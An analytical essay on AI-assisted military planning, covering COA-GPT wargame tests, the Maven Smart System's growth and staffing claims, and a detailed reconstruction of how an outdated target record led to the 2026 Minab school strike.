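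COA-GPT starts with a written prompt that instructs the model to act as a commander's assistant and includes short extracts from doctrine. The prompt allows the model to order a unit either to move to a point and fight whatever it meets, or to attack a particular enemy unit. The user adds the mission, a description of the terrain and a list of every unit on both sides with its exact position. Some versions also receive a map image. The model then names and summarises the plan and gives every friendly unit one order, in a format that other software can carry out. The user sees the plan drawn on a map, types in any changes and receives a new draft. A draft takes seconds, and the whole exchange takes a few minutes.

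Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and take an objective on the far side. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and each one that retreated over a bridge. Each version of COA-GPT produced five plans, and the researchers ran each plan ten times.

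The best version of COA-GPT had an average score 3.4 per cent below that of a human expert who played the scenario 15 times. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the expert or the older AI methods. The expert had an advantage in being able to redirect units throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start.

The test was generous in its human feedback, which consisted of the same two instructions every time. One was to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's. The other was to send only the scout to one of the bridges and split most of the remaining force into two groups to attack the enemy artillery. These instructions already contain much of a plan, so the higher scores after feedback partly reflect their human author's knowledge of the scenario.

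The scoring rule also shows how hard it is to measure the quality of a plan with a number. If all 16 units cross the river, the plan scores 230 whether they destroy all 17 enemy units and lose ten of their own or destroy nine and lose two. A commander who had to fight again the next day would probably not consider these outcomes equal.

### Gallitelli's objections

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, compares this scoring to the body count, the tally of enemy dead that American forces used to measure progress in Vietnam. He writes that units inflated the tally to please their superiors and that it was a poor measure of the Viet Cong's determination. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since COA-GPT's score also deducts friendly losses and the game counts casualties automatically, without inflating them. But he is right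 that the score leaves out civilian harm, the enemy's will and whether a tactical success serves any larger purpose.

Gallitelli's objection about uncertainty is stronger. COA-GPT has the position of every enemy unit, and its own units receive and follow every order. The simulation lacks what Clausewitz called "friction", the accidents and confusion that make simple things difficult in war. A plan may therefore score well only because the simulation is so orderly. Gallitelli calls this tactical overfitting, after models that fit their training examples so closely that they fail on new ones. The term does not quite apply, since GPT-4 Turbo was not trained on this battle. But Goecks and Waytowich judged and refined plans in only one scenario, which could have the same effect.

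Gallitelli also worries that a score based on destruction will favour attrition over an envelopment or a penetration that avoids unnecessary fighting. COA-GPT's prompt mentions these manoeuvres, but its score rewards them only if they lead to more crossings or better casualty figures. He also objects that a commander cannot trace how the model reached its plan. The summary with each plan is of limited help because the same model wrote it.

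He would keep the idea but rebuild the system. His "COA-GPT 2.0" would treat information as incomplete, simulate each plan under many different conditions and report the range of results. It would also revise its orders during the battle or prepare rules for likely contingencies. An invented example shows how this would help commanders. Plan A scores 230 if the enemy artillery is where the map shows it, but 40 if it has moved. Plan B scores 180 in the first case and 150 in the second. COA-GPT, which treats the map as correct, would rank plan A higher. Plan B has the higher average if the chance that the artillery has moved exceeds 31 per cent, and a cautious commander might choose it even if the chance were much lower. The software can do this calculation easily, but the intelligence staff still have to estimate the chance.

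### Manoeuvre and positional warfare

Peter Layton argues more broadly, in RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025), that planning with machines will tend towards positional warfare, in which a force takes up ground that the enemy has to attack and destroys the attackers faster than the enemy can replace them. He contrasts this with manoeuvre warfare, in which a force tries to surprise and panic enemy commanders until their will to resist collapses. A machine can model losses and replacement rates, but surprise depends on what a particular commander expects and fears, which the British theorist Basil Liddell Hart considered far harder to calculate than anything physical. Layton adds that a war may stagnate if both sides plan with machines.

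His evidence is weak, as he partly admits. He suggests that Ukraine's growing use of Delta, which combines battlefield information, may have contributed to the shift to positional fighting in 2023, but calls this "conceivable, but unprovable". Minefields and drones are more obvious explanations, and a shared picture of the battlefield favours neither manoeuvre nor positional fighting. He also cites Israel's use in Gaza of Lavender, which identified suspected members of Hamas. Its lists came to be dominated by foot soldiers, who were easier to find quickly than senior commanders. This shows how a force can drift towards whatever its software finds easily, but Lavender was selecting targets, not choosing between manoeuvre and positional fighting.

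The argument makes claims about both what AI can do and what armed forces reward. Layton thinks AI arguably cannot understand human will, but such judgements can quickly become outdated. A current language model can propose a feint and explain whom it should fool, although this does not show that the feint would work. The DASH 3 tools weighed risk, fuel, timing and routes in under a minute, which is progress on the parts of planning that Layton already considers suitable for machines.

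The claim about rewards is more likely to hold as models improve. If a simulation gives no credit for surprise, a better model will only get better at finding plans that don't use it. COA-GPT's test could not have rewarded surprise, because the enemy units had no commander to mislead and only moved to fixed positions and fired at whatever came within range. The bias would then come from the simulation and the score, both of which people can change.

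A researcher could test this by giving the same AI planners the same situations in two simulators. In one, the enemy would see everything and never change its plan. In the other, it would see only part of the map, guess where the attack was coming and move its reserve to meet it. If the planners proposed more feints and envelopments in the second simulator, the bias would come mainly from the scoring. If they still chose to hold ground even where surprise worked better, that would support Layton's view of machines. Human staffs should plan the same battles, since they may favour positional warfare too.

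Researchers would then need to test the plans against a human opponent who did not know whether a person or a machine had written them. They could measure who won, how long the opponent took to recognise the main attack, and how much of the opponent's reserve went to the wrong place. Gallitelli recommends live exercises in which both sides plan with AI. Such exercises would add real confusion and fatigue. Repeating the comparison with each new generation of models would show whether any preference for positional warfare was fading.

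The Air Force intends to use AI on both sides of its wargames, but does not yet have the simulator this test requires. Eliahu Niewood, who directs its studies and analysis, said in November 2026 that the fog of war was "not something we really know how to incorporate" (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). He hopes that AI personas of commanders and operators will help. But in the Taiwan wargame, which used older models, changing the simulated players' personalities made little difference. Until simulated commanders differ from one another as much as real ones do, a test of surprise needs a person commanding the other side.

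## The Maven Smart System and the shrinking of the staff

More than 100,000 people already use the Maven Smart System, a US military platform for intelligence, targeting and command, whereas none of the Air Force's planning tools was ready for operations. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, gave the 100,000 figure in September 2026. Officials say the platform lets a few people do work that once took many. Some military writers now want smaller headquarters as a result, although there is little evidence for these savings in staff.

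### What the system does

The fullest public account of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. It draws on official demonstrations, press reports and documents from Palantir, the platform's main software company, so it covers Maven's capabilities better than its accuracy.

Maven combines data from sources that analysts used to consult separately, sometimes on printouts from terminals in different places. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 sources by 2024. Sources for such systems include satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Maven also shows where friendly forces are.

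Users see all this on a map. Image-recognition models, including NGA's, put yellow boxes around possible targets, while blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects a target, and a program proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares these by time to strike, distance and fuel, then orders the strike and watches the result in the same system. In the earlier example, the battalion commander would see four yellow boxes and a list of weapons in range, but he would still have to work out whether the platoon was a feint.

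Another layer of Palantir's software provides language models, which officers can use to query the data in ordinary language, analyse uploaded documents and build assistants for particular jobs. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at NGA, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models can look for patterns across thousands of detections, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. These last two uses go well beyond processing data.

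These tools used Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, until a dispute between the company and the Pentagon in 2026. Anthropic refused to allow "any lawful use" of Claude or to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic is challenging in court, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS could not establish which, if any, would replace Claude in Maven. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that connecting another model to classified systems takes a lot of work. A headquarters that had cut its staff because a model did their work would have been vulnerable during the change.

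Human analysts review and validate the software's image labels, and users choose the target and the weapon. A request to strike then goes up the chain of command for approval (Probasco 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*). CSIS does not explain whether the software stops an unvalidated detection from reaching the next step. CSIS also claims that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates.

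### From drone video to the whole Pentagon

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir stepped in soon afterwards. The system took its present shape in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began in late 2020. In the first exercise, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in a commercial satellite image, and a Marine missile unit hit it.

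Developers then revised the software in 90-day cycles, with their engineers sitting beside the soldiers. Probasco found that soldiers who had doubted that AI would work for artillery came to use it, but switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling. This is appropriate reliance, but it depends on users knowing the job well enough to notice such declines.

Breaking Defense explains that NGA handled the project's imagery work while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office ran the Smart System. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, put the whole Smart System under the digital office and ordered that it become a programme of record, with a regular place in the budget, by the end of September. Harper's report, published eight days before the deadline, mentions the order but not whether the department had carried it out. In November the department renamed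 the office the Super Intelligence Office, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that its existing programmes will continue.

Mazol said that the number of users had doubled from about 50,000 in January, as commands signed up during the war with Iran. Earlier growth is harder to trace, because CSIS reports 20,000 users for the Smart System in May 2025, the same figure that Whitworth gave for NGA Maven.

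Staffs now also use the platform for logistics, readiness and budgeting. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported that, according to Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. With fewer systems, officers copy less information between them and have fewer chances to make errors, but faults in the shared platform become more dangerous.

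NATO acquired a version of the Maven Smart System in March 2025. NATO members had already joined a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023, helped by a feature that limits what each user can see according to role and clearance. Allied officers looking at the same map may therefore see different information.

### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known claim about staff savings comes from Probasco's study, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She writes that the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of a cell in the Iraq war that "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". CSIS, Tom's Hardware and Army Times (*This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*) all repeat the comparison, which can make it look better established than it is.

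Probasco does not say who measured the performance or what they counted. Her team interviewed unnamed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The team wanted to learn how these people had built the software, and the study's account of the results seems to rest largely on the interviews.

The two headcounts may also cover different groups. The 20 people worked in the cell itself, while the 2,000 apparently include everyone who supported the Iraq cell. At least 21 companies helped to develop Maven, and some of their engineers worked alongside the soldiers during exercises. Other people had labelled the images that trained the models. Some of the labour may therefore have moved out of the headquarters. The Iraq cell also worked in a real war, whereas Scarlet Dragon used simulations and practice targets. A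 fair test would have two cells work through the same scenario, one with Maven and one without, while examiners counted everyone who contributed and checked how many targets were correct.

Claims about speed have similar gaps. Brigadier General John Cogbill told a conference in 2024 that a "digital target pass" took 743 minutes in the first Scarlet Dragon exercise and now took less than one. That interval is measurable, but it covers handing over a target, not deciding whether to strike it. The 743-minute figure also comes from the first trial of a new method, so it does not show how fast the Army's established methods were.

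Army leaders have set a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. Twenty people sharing the work would have 72 seconds for each decision, while one commander approving them all would have 3.6 seconds. The corps's own account, *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, describes a "1,000 Decisions an hour" exercise in June 2023 as a way to make sure its data was ready. It also presents the corps's ability to review sensitive targets within two hours as an achievement. The hourly goal can hardly apply to decisions that need that much care.

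US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, makes a more modest claim that is easier to assess. During the war with Iran it put data scientists and engineers on its operations floor, and its chief data and AI officer described the results in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). According to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, one tool used Maven's data to summarise the previous 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken four to five hours of staff time. If the staff did this once a day, the tool saves about half of one person's working day, less the time spent checking. The official said that about half of the roughly 33 tools the command built were still in use. Nobody outside the command has verified these figures, but the command could check the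 summaries against its own records of flights and cargo.

### Agent Network and GenAI.mil

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) that goes further by offering commanders options as well as summaries. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) says in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options "within seconds". Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, are contractors, and the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners. The first uses are in military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*.

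An agent that scans continuously can report something before the commander or anyone else asks about it. It might notice the enemy moving in the woods to the north while everyone is watching the road, but it could also fill the commander's day with whatever is easy for the software to detect.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports two doubts about AI agents. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that a language model can do only so much computing for each piece of text it produces, so it will make things up when a task needs more. This argument is weak against agents, which can pass hard calculations to ordinary software. An intelligence security official not directly involved in the project raised the more practical concern that so many Pentagon offices are building agents that tracking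 each one's performance is a major challenge, and governing them all will be nearly impossible.

The June announcement promised rigorous testing and operational evaluation, but no results appear to be public as of late November 2026. Outsiders therefore know how fast Agent Network is supposed to be, but they can't yet judge the quality of the options it produces.

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a separate portal for general-purpose models, starting with Google's Gemini. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reports that the portal added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. By November the department was planning to add more. The portal reached 1.5 million users in six months, according to War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*.

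Military personnel use AI for much of a staff's routine writing. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* invites personnel without coding skills to build AI agents for tasks such as drafting after-action reports and turning images into memos. Williams's *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents*, in TechRadar, reports that they have built more than 100,000 agents, which handle about 25,000 sessions a day on unclassified networks. That averages one session per agent every four days, so many of the agents probably see little use.

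The Air Force's personnel centre suggests that users can now get a first, second and third opinion from different models. This could reduce the danger of every staff making the same mistake, if users ask for the other opinions. It will not help if all three models work from the same false report.

### The smaller headquarters

*The Machine Staff*, an article in War on the Rocks, argues that AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information. The part that coordinates that information and is accountable for it would stay largely intact.

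The article starts with the running estimate, a staff section's regularly updated assessment of its own field, such as supply or the enemy. Collecting data and assembling briefings would be the first work to automate because they need little judgement. Synthesising intelligence and developing courses of action are harder to automate, and for these tasks officers would question the machine's analysis instead of building their own. Commanders would still decide how much risk to accept. On this view, giving every section an AI assistant without changing the organisation would waste much of the opportunity.

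The main benefit of a smaller headquarters would be survival. It needs less equipment and gives off fewer electronic signals, so it can disperse more easily and is harder for drones to find. It would still be safer if machines analysed only about as well as people.

A smaller staff would not necessarily be easier to coordinate. According to the article, each new specialty, such as cyber or space, has to reconcile its work with every other. Eight sections make 28 pairs that must coordinate, and ten make 45. If a headquarters halves the size of every section, the number of pairs stays the same. To reduce the burden, it must merge sections or let software reconcile their estimates. Software can do this only if someone has entered each section's constraints, such as the three jets on the ramp in Groen's example.

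The article itself warns that people who seem surplus in normal times may be needed to take over when a network link fails or a section chief is lost in a crisis. Suppose, with invented figures, that a headquarters has eight sections and that each officer has a 10 per cent chance of being out of action. The chance that at least one section has nobody left is about 0.08 per cent with four qualified officers in every section, and nearly 8 per cent with two. This treats each loss as independent, although a single missile could kill a whole section. A small headquarters that the enemy fails to find may therefore still be safer than a large one that the enemy hits.

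The article also warns that officers may trust polished output they did not build, and that a staff may forget how to plan without machines. It recommends cutting the most posts among people who produce information and the fewest among experts who can challenge it. But Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's argument about practice is stronger here than for a staff that only gains an assistant, because the cuts would remove the junior posts where many of those experts presumably learned.

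*The Machine Staff* proposes that the Pentagon test alternative staff designs at one headquarters. A useful pilot would compare at least three staffs on the same exercise: the present one, the present one with AI, and a smaller one with AI. If examiners compared only the first and last, they could not separate the effect of the AI from the effect of having fewer people. Halfway through the exercise, they should cut the network and remove a section chief from each staff. A pilot lasting a few months would not show whether the smaller staff was training its own successors.

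### Choosing from a machine's list

Under this proposal, the commander would still make the decision, but machines would do more of the work before it. An essay from E-International Relations (2022) argues that this separation is misleading because a decision is the output of a process, not a single moment. It compares the process to a recipe, where using chilli powder instead of nutmeg changes the dinner before anyone eats it. In the same way, a commander who chooses among options that software has selected may already have given up some control.

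The essay's military example is the decision point, a moment in an operation when planners expect the commander to make a key choice. Staffs list the relevant events and the planned responses in a table. In the platoon example, an entry might read, "If a second platoon joins the first by 20:00, commit the reserve." If software reports a second platoon at 19:40 and the commander gives the order, he has formally made the decision, but his staff's rule and the software's detection had already settled much of it.

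Human staffs also shape decisions this way. A commander who picks one of three plans may never see the ones the staff rejected. The essay therefore shows that control can pass to whoever prepares the options, but it does not show that a machine prepares them worse. A commander can ask a human staff why they dropped a plan, and can learn over time what those officers tend to overlook. A ranking program may apply the same preferences in every headquarters that uses it, but it can also keep a complete record of rejected options, which a tired staff seldom will.

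Officials reply that people keep the final authority. In its announcement, the Department of War promises that Agent Network "ensures commanders remain in charge of every decision". According to tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, a Croatian report relaying Reuters, Palantir similarly says that its Maven software does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

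This reply is about who may give an order and who answers for it, whereas the essay is about what influences the order, so both can be right. A commander may have full authority to choose among three strikes without knowing that a program left out a fourth because it would take longer. To answer the essay, officials would need to show that commanders use their authority to look beyond the program's list.

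Usage records could show how often commanders reject every option, ask for more or add their own, and how long they take to approve one. But a low rejection rate could mean either that commanders are deferring or that the options are good.

An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could use software that finds ten workable options but displays only three. Half of a group of officers would see the three fastest, the other half would see the three least dangerous to civilians, and all of them could ask for the rest. If both halves made similar choices, the officers would be exercising their authority as the Pentagon says they do. If their choices depended on which list they saw, whoever set the ranking would be making much of the decision. Other officers should receive lists from a human staff, to show whether machine-made lists have more influence.

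The Pentagon is best placed to collect this evidence, since Maven already handles much of the work from detection to strike in one system, but outsiders might not see it. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts have urged the renamed office to share more information with the public, as its predecessor used to.

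## The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city of about 80,000 people in southern Iran. It was the first day of the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran. The school's site had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful force in Iran's military. The main US target database still listed the site as military. US Central Command, which carried out the strike, was using the Maven Smart System to prepare its targets.

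The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which also appeared as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its main sources are unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry. They blamed an accumulation of small failures rather than a single catastrophic decision. Many later articles retell this investigation, so their agreement with it adds little evidence.

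### The death toll and the inquiries

Most published counts of the dead fall between 156 and 182. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The local prosecutor counted 156. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, gives figures that add up to the same total: 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 school staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic.

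Earlier Iranian figures were higher. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* still gives 168 as the total killed, alongside the prosecutor's count. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, quotes state media as saying that 168 children and 14 teachers died, a total of 182. Somebody may have mistaken the total of 168 for the number of children. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed lists with dozens of names and matched some of them to details on body bags and caskets, but this could not establish a total.

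Evidence of American responsibility emerged quickly. By 4 March, NPR had examined commercial satellite images that suggested a precision strike on the neighbouring military complex and perhaps outdated targeting information (Michigan Public, *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported*, 2026). A week later, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reported that weapons analysts had identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not possess.

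Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, ordered a full investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The general submitted the investigation in April, according to *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), another Bloomberg report, published by the Los Angeles Times. In May, Cooper told the House of Representatives that the impact was linked to an American attack. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections. On 27 November, more than three weeks after the vote, ABC Color reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings and Washington had not accepted responsibility. Families of the victims had begun a civil case in Tehran three days earlier.

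The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The UN mission concluded in September that the United States had failed to do this, that the failure "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had achieved nothing for human rights. Administration officials have said repeatedly that the United States does not target civilians, but that claim is about intent, while the mission's finding on verification is about what the planners did to find out who was there.

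### How the record stayed wrong

Satellite images from 2013 show the school's site inside the IRGC compound. By 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps, according to *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo* by the Slovenian outlet 24ur. The available information could therefore show whether the building was a school, which made the question a puzzle rather than a mystery in Dstl's terms.

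In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded a remark in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the database that planners use to develop targets, and the remark never reached commanders. Bloomberg's sources mention only changes to the site, while the New York Times reported that the analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. This difference matters because a note about new walls still needs interpreting, but the word "school" should have prompted an urgent check. Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database.

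The New York Times also reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the pitch and painted walls had been visible for at least a year. The age of the imagery may therefore explain less of the error than it seems to. Reviewers may have mistaken a visible school for part of a base because the label led them to expect a base.

CNN also reported in July that the staff had received warnings. According to Aydogan's summary of the report, the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts for information that needed rechecking, and commanders set them aside. Two sources said commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, according to CNN's text on the website of the broadcaster KEYT. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated the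 intelligence on mobile and higher-threat sites first, and left fixed ones like the school largely unverified.

That order makes sense for hitting targets, because a missile launcher may move overnight while a building stays where it is. It makes less sense for protecting civilians, because the coordinates of a fixed site remain correct for decades and don't show whether its use has changed.

### The target database and optional vetting

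MIDB, the database that still listed the school as an IRGC facility, dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency is responsible for it. Pentagon doctrine describes it as the authoritative source on foreign installations and the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists. One missed update could therefore leave a school recorded as a target and keep it off the no-strike list.

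The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned in 2020 that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. Its replacement, MARS, is supposed to automate more of the work. Both systems are in use, but the move to MARS is years late. Authoritative target data still comes from MIDB, according to Pentagon doctrine revised in April 2026. At least two systems that analysts use to record remarks about imagery have historically had no connection to MIDB.

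Outdated target data was a problem long before Maven. In the mid-2010s, some target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the military set out to update several thousand outdated targets there. Updating the critical ones took more than a year.

A step called target vetting could have caught the error later. After a command assembles its target list, the commander may ask for a review of the intelligence behind it, including any new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. Doctrine makes this review optional, but a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it would be "unthinkable" for targets on the opening day of a campaign. Central Command did vet targets before the war, but according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick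 thousands of targets*, it is unclear whether it began this formal process.

In the same article, Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. If he is right, the shortage of people able to question a target began long before the recent staff cuts.

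### What is known about Maven's part

Officials have confirmed that Maven helped plan the campaign as a whole. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Cooper said that AI helped his staff get through vast amounts of data while people kept the final authority.

The evidence about Maven's part in the Minab strike comes only from the unnamed officials. They told Bloomberg that the misclassified site went into Maven along with other potential targets and "ultimately emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets". This could mean that the software ranked the site highly, or that people chose it while using the software. EconoTimes takes the first reading, saying that Maven included the site among those recommended for attack. On either reading, the site was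 misclassified before it went into Maven. Nobody has reported that Maven's image recognition mistook the school for a base, so the error rates of such models do little to explain this case.

The evidence about Claude, the language model then connected to Maven, has a similar gap. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes it as scanning and summarising documents. Neither article traces the Minab site to Claude.

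The officials cited by Bloomberg also alleged that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. If the allegation is true, these staff showed the less visible form of automation bias, because they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. Most of the experiments on overreliance instead gave people a recommendation to accept or reject.

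This is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that the target-development platform did issue warnings. The platform may have been separate from Maven, or the alerts may have reached commanders but not the staff who were waiting for one. If Maven displayed the alerts, the staff's expectation was reasonable and the fault lay with whoever overrode them. If it did not, the staff were depending on a function Maven may never have had. The full investigation may show whether Maven displayed the alerts, which would affect what the Pentagon needs to fix.

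Palantir has said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that people who use such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract. Palantir could therefore be right about its obligations even if its customers misunderstood what they had bought.

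After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. The company could evidently build such a check within months, but that does not show that anyone had asked for it before February.

Former officials told Albergotti in March that people were to blame. They said the compound was probably a deliberate target, meaning one that staff had selected in advance. It would have been on a list that the military has compiled over decades and its lawyers scrutinise, and human reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this error, since a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have prevented it.

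That last claim depends on someone telling the AI to look. According to Albergotti, the military usually used software to compare satellite images only after a person had noticed an anomaly. In this case, the people who most needed the comparison had no reason to request it. His article also appeared six months before the allegation that staff had relied on Maven to catch such errors, so his sources were not responding to that allegation.

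David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said at a conference on 23 October 2026 that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. It is probably right, and Bloomberg did not report otherwise. Staff could have expected too much of the software even if a person approved the strike and people caused the original mistake.

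Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at Central Command, said in March that a commander would ultimately be held responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer", Military Times reported. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell which commander that would be, or what the commander knew about the record's age.

### A thousand targets in a day

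US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to The New Indian Express, the administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, and staff had only days to assess and approve these targets after diplomatic talks collapsed. In earlier wars, staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, which included assessing how well each one served the operation's aims. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes.

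Central Command has not published figures for how long it takes to check a target. If, for illustration, an analyst spends two hours confirming what is at each site, a list of 1,000 targets requires 2,000 hours, or 250 eight-hour shifts. To finish in four days, a command would need about 63 analysts doing nothing else.

By February, staff had prepared many of the targets over several years. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* reports that they also added hundreds of new locations in the weeks before the attack. For a long-prepared target, staff already have the coordinates, a description and perhaps a choice of weapon, but they still need to check that the description is true. The Minab site seems to have been one of these older targets, so the error had probably gone uncorrected for years.

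A quicker check might have been enough. If an analyst needed only ten minutes to compare a recent image of each target with its description, checking a thousand targets would take about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. This check might well reveal a football pitch beside brightly painted walls, though it would not reveal a weapons store in a basement. It depends on having recent images, which means scheduling satellites and reserving analysts' time well before the order to attack.

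Maven saved time in assembling and ranking targets, but someone still needed to check the Minab record against the current state of the site. A headquarters could use the hours Maven saves for such checks or for attacking more targets. According to the officials, the order to strike so much so quickly pushed Central Command towards attacking more targets.

### Testing the safeguards

#### Image dates on display

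One common proposal is to show planners how old each image or record is. CNN's report suggests that something close to this was already in place and did not work, because commanders saw that the data was old and went ahead. So many records were out of date that the warning was also a poor guide to which ones were wrong, since it would have appeared beside buildings that were still barracks as well as beside the school. A date would have helped only if somebody had been required to act on it before the strike could proceed.

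#### Linked databases

A link between the analyst's tool and MIDB would have addressed the failure more directly. A planner opening the record could have seen the 2019 remark about this specific building. That might have stopped the strike, especially if the remark said "school".

But several later reviews of the same building left the database unchanged, so displaying the note would not have guaranteed a correction. The link would work better if a disputed classification suspended the target until a named person resolved the dispute. It would not help with a site that no analyst had commented on.

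#### Mandatory vetting

If Central Command skipped the formal vetting process, making it mandatory could have helped, because the process includes reviewing new imagery and disagreements about a target. If the command carried out the vetting, it missed the error, and a requirement to vet would have made no difference.

The value of vetting also depends on whether reviewers have independent information. According to the New Indian Express, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the Minab target, and confidence in its classification remained high throughout. Suppose, for illustration, that five reviewers each had an even chance of spotting the error and judged independently. All five would miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. If they all start from the same label and the same old image, however, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the label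 is correct. A lawyer who receives a file describing a naval facility can confirm that a naval facility is a lawful target, but cannot tell from the file that the building is a school. To catch such an error, mandatory vetting would have to require a recent image and a new assessment of what the site is now.

#### Civilian-protection staff

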